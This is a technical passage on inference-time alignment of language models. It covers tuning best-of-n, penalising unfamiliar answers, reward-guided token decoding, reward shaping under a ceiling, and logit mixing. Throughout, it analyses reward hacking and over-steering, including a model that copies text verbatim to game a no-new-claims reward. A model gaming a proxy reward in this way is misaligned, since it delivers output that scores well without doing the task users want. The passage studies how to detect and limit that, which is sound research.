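Because V(n) depends only on the curve Q, a developer can generate one large pool of answers, label their true quality and estimate the result of best-of-n for every n up to the size of the pool. Khalaf and colleagues automate this with HedgeTune, which can tune n, the temperature of soft best-of-n or the μ of Best-of-Poisson. It converts the proxy scores to percentile ranks, calculates how true quality changes with the chosen setting and finds the value where the rate of change is zero. HedgeTune needs a true score for each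 answer as well as a proxy score, so the developer must pay for human labels, a strong judge model or a larger reward model.

The first test used 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and a proxy that matched true quality except among its highest-scoring answers, which it ranked in reverse order. Even when this error affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. A more realistic test used small reward models trained on a larger one's preferences. Where hacking occurred, tuning the temperature let soft best-of-n reach the peak quality without the decline at larger n. Where a proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was to ignore it.

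Gui and colleagues' tail calibration uses labels to decide whether n needs a limit. It compares the quality of the highest-scoring answers with the average for the same prompts. If the top answers are worse than average, the developer limits n to the value that worked best on the labelled data. The comparison uses only ranks, so the reward scale doesn't affect it. Tail calibration also differs from the reward model's overall calibration, which can look good even when the top of the ranking is wrong.

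They applied this to a public dataset with 32 answers per prompt, each marked right or wrong. Among the 65 combinations of 13 learned reward models and five tasks, the top eighth of answers was worse than average in only six, all of which involved writing Python code. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at n = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. Three others lowered accuracy from the start, and InternLM2-7B lost 17.1 points. Reward hacking was therefore rare up to n = 32, but severe where it occurred.

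Gui and colleagues chose the limits on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The limits raised accuracy over best-of-32 by 0.85 points across all 65 combinations and by 9.2 points across the six problem combinations. Soft best-of-n applied to ranks, with a temperature chosen from the same labels, gained 0.68 and 9.2 points, so neither method was clearly better. Ordinary ranking accuracy was nearly as good as tail calibration at predicting where a limit would help. The spread of the highest scores, which needs no labels, was useless for this.

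The best n can also depend on the reward model's input. In another experiment, Tulu-3 8B scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at n = 64 when the model was given both the question and the answer, with no clear decline by n = 256. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6 points. Replacing the question with a placeholder in the usual chat format largely removed this decline, so the unfamiliar format probably contributed as much as the missing question.

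### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Some methods try to make a large n safe without first finding the best n. One earlier method penalises the χ² divergence, a measure of drift that gives heavy weight to answers whose probability has risen a lot. Sriraman and Block, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), both report that this method prevented the decline at large n but mostly failed to beat ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

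Sriraman and Block instead penalise a policy only for the part of an answer's probability that exceeds M times its probability under the reference policy. Ordinary best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by up to n, so this penalty separates the sharpness of the selection from the number of samples. They prove that with a suitable penalty, the win rate against the reference policy doesn't fall as n grows. They also prove that ordinary best-of-n is optimal for win rate if n is well chosen. Both results assume the reward model ranks typical pairs of answers accurately.

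Yu and colleagues lower the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar, an approach they call caution. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using answers that the language model itself wrote. The prediction is usually good for typical answers and poor for strange ones, so the adjusted reward is

r − λ · (squared prediction error)

Training the network requires only prompts and the model's own answers, not quality labels, but choosing λ well still requires some way to check quality.

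They generated up to 512 answers per problem with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The predictor saw only school mathematics problems (GSM8K) in training, so the other two tests were unfamiliar. Each cell gives the accuracy at the best n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

| Test | Reward model only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
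| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution nearly removed the decline in accuracy and raised the peak. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% appears to come from comparing caution's best accuracy with the ordinary method's accuracy at n = 512. When both use 512 answers, the gain is 9.6 percentage points. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best, so using the reward model made the results worse.

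Some of the benefit of caution may come from formatting. In the example that Yu and colleagues analyse, the rejected answer was wrong, but it also lacked the required format for the final result. Preferring familiar answers could also mean rejecting a correct but unusual solution, which would be a bigger problem in creative writing than in school mathematics.

Doubling the reward scores would halve the relative strength of the caution penalty, so Yu and colleagues give the reward and the prediction error the same variance before combining them. In a separate GSM8K test at n = 512, raising the penalty's weight from 0.2 to 0.6 increased accuracy from 72.5% to 80.2%, and a weight of 0.8 gave 81.0%. A more powerful predictor made the results slightly worse, because it also learned to predict the reward model's representations of strange answers.

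## How strongly can a reward steer decoding before quality falls?

No single strength is safe for every model, because the effect of a reward on decoding depends on the scale of its scores and their accuracy on unfinished text. In one test on Qwen3-8B, steering at a reward strength of 0.5 did no visible harm. At higher strengths the proxy reward kept rising, but a judge came to prefer the unsteered model's answers. A low cap on the reward at each token prevented this.

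### Scoring an unfinished answer

Reward-guided decoding gives each candidate for the next token a score:

score(token) = log π_ref(token) + r/β

Here r is the reward for continuing with that token. The decoder picks the token with the highest score, or samples with probabilities proportional to exp(score). An ordinary reward model rates complete answers, so the main difficulty is finding a reward for an unfinished answer.

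At each step, *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) adds each of the 10 most likely tokens to the text so far and scores the 10 results with the reward model. This needs no training beyond the reward model itself, but that model learned from complete answers, so its scores for unfinished text are less reliable. Wang, Lin and colleagues note that these scores also tend to vary more, and they suspect this is why ARGS needed a lower reward strength in their experiments (0.5, against 1.5 for the next method).

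In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a second network, called a value function, to predict from a partial answer the final reward if the reference policy wrote the rest. One version learns from the final rewards of sampled answers. Another learns to match its prediction at each point to the average of its predictions one token later.

The prediction is hard to learn. On pairs of answers that people had compared, the value functions picked the preferred answer about 63% of the time, against 71% for the reward model they imitated. Using them to steer every token did little for helpfulness and harmlessness. Wang, Lin and colleagues had even less success with controlled decoding on Llama3-8B-Instruct. With one reward model, the average reward dropped noticeably even at low steering strengths, and with another it rose by at most 0.06 points. Doubling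 the training data didn't help.

### Why the reward scale matters again

Guided decoding adds the reward to a log probability, so the size of the reward matters at every token, whereas best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers.

Suppose the reference policy gives one token a probability of 90% and another 1%, so their log probabilities differ by 4.5. If the decoder always takes the highest score, it picks the second token only when that token's reward is more than 4.5β higher. That is 9 points at a strength (1/β) of 0.5 and 2.25 points at a strength of 2. Doubling the reward model's scores would halve both figures, measured on the original scale.

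A strength that suits one reward model can be far too high for another. Khanov and colleagues, who introduced ARGS, used a strength of 1.5 for LLaMA-7B and 2 for a family of smaller models. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) ran ARGS as a baseline with a strength of 0.5 on four benchmarks and 1 on a fifth.

### How small pushes add up

The decoder applies the reward at every token, so drift from the reference policy adds up. Suppose each step offers two equally likely tokens, and the reward favours one of them by half a point. At a strength of 1, the favoured token's probability rises from 50% to 62%, which adds 0.03 nats of drift per token, or 3.9 nats over 128 tokens. At a strength of 2, the total is 14.2 nats, more than the 10 nats from best-of-60,000 sampling.

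With a perfect value function and rewards between 0 and B, the drift can't exceed B/β, the same bound as for whole answers. This is because the value before a token is the average of the possible values after it, so only the change in value affects the choice of token. Over a whole answer, those changes add up to the final reward minus the reward expected at the start, which is at most B.

ARGS has no such protection, because it can reward the same feature many times. Suppose a reward model gives 0.1 extra points to any text that ends on an upbeat word. If only the complete answer is scored, this bonus is added at most once, which at a strength of 1 makes the answer about 1.1 times as likely. ARGS can add the bonus after every token. If all 128 tokens received it, the answer would become about 360,000 times as likely as one that never did, other things being equal. Accordingly, the general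 bound that Wang, Lin and colleagues prove for token-by-token steering is T · B/β, where T is the maximum number of tokens.

A decoder can also steer once per block of tokens instead of at every token. In this blockwise decoding, it samples several short blocks from the model, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward and repeats. Mudgal and colleagues found that this improved helpfulness and harmlessness much more than steering each token, although best-of-n still did better at the same drift. Shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between quality and drift.

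Repeated selection can steer decoding strongly even with few candidates. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compared methods by the lowest of several rewards and found that choosing among 4 continuations every 16 tokens beat choosing among 16 complete answers of 256 tokens. But the 16 choices in a 256-token answer allow up to 10.2 nats of drift, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16, which gives frequent selection an advantage in this comparison.

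### Over-steering and reward hacking

Steering decoding too strongly can cause reward hacking or over-steering, in which the text degrades so badly that even the proxy reward falls. A developer who watches only that reward will notice over-steering but not hacking.

When Khanov and colleagues increased the strength of reward steering in LLaMA-7B, the average reward rose to a peak and then declined, and at high strengths the answers were less relevant to the prompt. They suggest that strong steering favours tokens that score well immediately at the expense of the answer as a whole.

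At a strength of 1.5, the average reward was 6.87, compared with 5.73 without steering. The paper calls this a 19.56% improvement, but that percentage means little because the scores' zero point is arbitrary. GPT-4 rated the steered answer at least as good as the unsteered one 64% of the time. This "win–tie rate" counts every tie as a success, so two equally good methods would score above 50%.

Wang, Lin and colleagues found reward hacking when they applied ARGS to Qwen3-8B. They used 1,000 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and tried steering strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. GPT-4 compared the steered and unsteered answers on 300 of the prompts. They saw no sign of hacking at 0.5. At higher strengths the average reward increased, but the steered answers won or tied less than 40% of the time.

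They then capped each token's reward at 5 or 2. Both caps lowered the average reward and gave higher win–tie rates than uncapped steering at the higher strengths. With the cap at 2, hacking did not appear even at those strengths.

The lower cap may have worked largely by removing much of the steering. The unsteered model's complete answers averaged 2.76 on this reward model, so many acceptable continuations probably scored above 2. With the cap, they all get the same reward, and the choice among them depends on the reference policy's probabilities. The reward can still steer the decoder away from low-scoring continuations, because the cap limits only high rewards.

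### The best reward under a ceiling

Wang, Lin and colleagues ask which rewards between 0 and a ceiling B would lead the best policy to give the most useful answers on average. They prove that every answer whose usefulness is above a threshold should get B, and every answer below it should get 0.

Raising one answer's reward makes that answer more likely and all the others less likely. This raises the policy's average usefulness only if the answer is more useful than the current average. To maximize average usefulness, every answer above the average should therefore get the highest reward allowed, and every answer below it the lowest. The cutoff is the average usefulness of the policy these rewards produce.

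In their earlier example, a slanted answer was worth 1 and a neutral one 2, and tripling the reward gap raised the neutral answer's share from 10% to 69%. This tripling is the step for a ceiling of 3 and β = 1. The average usefulness is then 1.69, which is also the threshold. If the neutral answer had started at 90%, the threshold would have been 1.99, so each prompt needs its own threshold.

The step can reward several good answers instead of only the best one. In an example with five answers and a ceiling of 2, the best answer was rare, and rewarding it alone gave an average usefulness of 1.06. A softened step that also rewarded other good answers, which were more common, gave 1.39.

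The ceiling limits how far the policy can move, but by the theorem, the best reward under that ceiling is as sharp as possible. With a ceiling of 3 and β = 1, an answer just above the threshold gains a factor of about 20 in probability relative to one just below it, however small the real difference between them.

The proof also assumes that the developer knows how useful each answer really is. In the three-answer example, the reward model overrates the flawed answers. Building the step from its scores at β = 1 gives:

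| Reward | Threshold | Good | Flawed | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | None | 36.2% | 19.8% | 0.72 |
| Step, ceiling 2 | 0.93 | 44.9% | 0.45% | 0.90 |
| Step, ceiling 6 | Just below 2 | 96.9% | 1.0% | 1.94 |
| Step, ceiling 7 | 3.24 | 4.8% | 52.3% | 0.10 |

The step function works very well while its threshold is below the good answers' score of 2, because good and flawed answers then receive the same reward. A slightly higher ceiling moves the threshold above 2, so the good answers receive no reward and most of the output is flawed.

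### A softer step

For practical use, Wang, Lin and colleagues replace the step with a sigmoid, a curve that others had already used in training:

r′ = B · σ(α · (r − m))

Here m is the prompt's threshold and α sets the steepness. At α = 0 every answer gets the same reward, so the reward does not steer decoding. As α grows, the curve approaches the step.

This reward can be much steeper than the original near the threshold. With B = 10 and α = 2, the values used in one setting, a one-point gap centred on the threshold becomes 4.6 points, while a one-point gap that begins three points above the threshold almost disappears.

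Steepness did no harm when the ceiling was low. The average reward kept rising as α increased, and even the hard step worked. With a high ceiling, the proxy reward itself rose at first and then fell, so this was over-steering. A few tokens received very large rewards and the rest almost none, which pulled the text far from what the model would normally write.

The tested method is milder than the theory in two other ways. It lowers the ceiling for prompts whose candidates all score about the same, so it doesn't turn a trivial difference into a large one, as GRPO's normalisation can. It also limits how much answers above the threshold count when the threshold is calculated. In theory, they count exp(B/β) times as much as the others, or 148 times at a ceiling of 10 and a strength of 0.5, but the code caps this weight at 2 for numerical stability. If rewards were normally distributed, the cap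 would lower the threshold from about 1.85 standard deviations above the average to about 0.3.

With ARGS, the softened step raised the average reward by 0.10 to 0.32 points over unshaped steering in four combinations of model and dataset, and GPT-4 rated its answers at least as good 59% to 75% of the time. The softened step also earned a higher average reward than min–max scaling in all four. When one reward model steered the text and another scored it, the gains varied more, from 0.06 to 0.31 points across three tests, although these figures are hard to compare because the scales differ. The softened step had two extra settings to tune, so part of its advantage may come from tuning.

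### Diversity

Steering hardly changed the diversity scores in these experiments, but the scores measure only repetition within a single answer, so a model that gave everyone the same well-written answer would score highly. Each score is the product of the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are not repeats.

Khanov and colleagues found that steering raised the diversity score from 0.619 to 0.670 when the model always picked the top-scoring token. Without steering, the model tended to repeat its own questions. But always picking the top token gives the same answer whenever a prompt is repeated. Sampling from the steered scores instead raised diversity to 0.772, close to the 0.783 of a common sampling method without steering, but lowered the average reward from 6.87 to 6.56.

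The formula suggests that steering makes separate answers more alike. Suppose an answer involves ten choices between two equally good continuations, and the reward model scores one of them a point higher each time. The chance of getting all ten favoured continuations is 0.1% without steering, 0.9% at a strength of 0.5, and 28% at a strength of 2.

### Adjusting the strength after training

A developer who has already trained a model with one β can imitate another without retraining. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, run the trained model and the reference policy side by side and mix their logits:

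λ · trained + (1 − λ) · reference

Under the formula for the best policy, the log ratio between the trained and reference models equals r/β plus a constant. Multiplying this log ratio by λ therefore gives the best policy for β/λ. A λ of 0 restores the reference policy, 1 gives the trained model, and 2 halves the effective β. In the three-answer example, a model trained at β = 0.5 gives 96.2% flawed answers. Setting λ to 0.25 would cut this to 1.7%, the same as training at β = 2.

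The equivalence between mixing and retraining is exact for whole answers and approximate when the decoder mixes one token at a time. Liu and colleagues trained a model to summarize Reddit posts at β = 0.1 and used mixing to imitate values from 0.2 to 0.01. The win rates closely matched those of models retrained at each value, and they also showed that the original penalty of β = 0.1 had been too strong. Mixing roughly doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, so a developer might use it to find a good β and then retrain once.

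High values of λ ruined the text. In one test, a model had to rewrite arguments for and against a policy as natural prose without adding new claims. With λ close to 0, it invented claims. At 2 it wrote a faithful summary, and at 5 it copied the arguments word for word and added stray characters. Copying is reward hacking here because it avoids new claims without rewriting the arguments. The stray characters show that the model was also losing coherence.

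### Guidance strength in image models

Image generators show a similar rise and fall. Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, steer a large image generator using two versions of a smaller one, taken before and after reward training. The large generator turns random noise into a picture over many steps. At each step, the method multiplies the difference between the small models' predictions by a strength w and adds the result to the large model's prediction. It does not use the reward itself during generation.

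As w increased from 0.5 to 8 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 (one test used a narrower range), five of the six quality scores rose to a peak and then fell, while the score for legible text in images levelled off. Scores for human preference and for correct composition, such as the right number of objects, peaked at a w of about 2 to 4. At w = 2, the composition score rose from 0.68 to 0.90.

Xie and colleagues call the decline over-optimisation. Some of the scores that fell were the same ones used to train the small model, so at least part of the decline is over-steering rather than reward hacking. For video, they report results only at w = 1, where the scores for visual quality and for matching the prompt improved, so their experiments don't show where video quality would start to fall.
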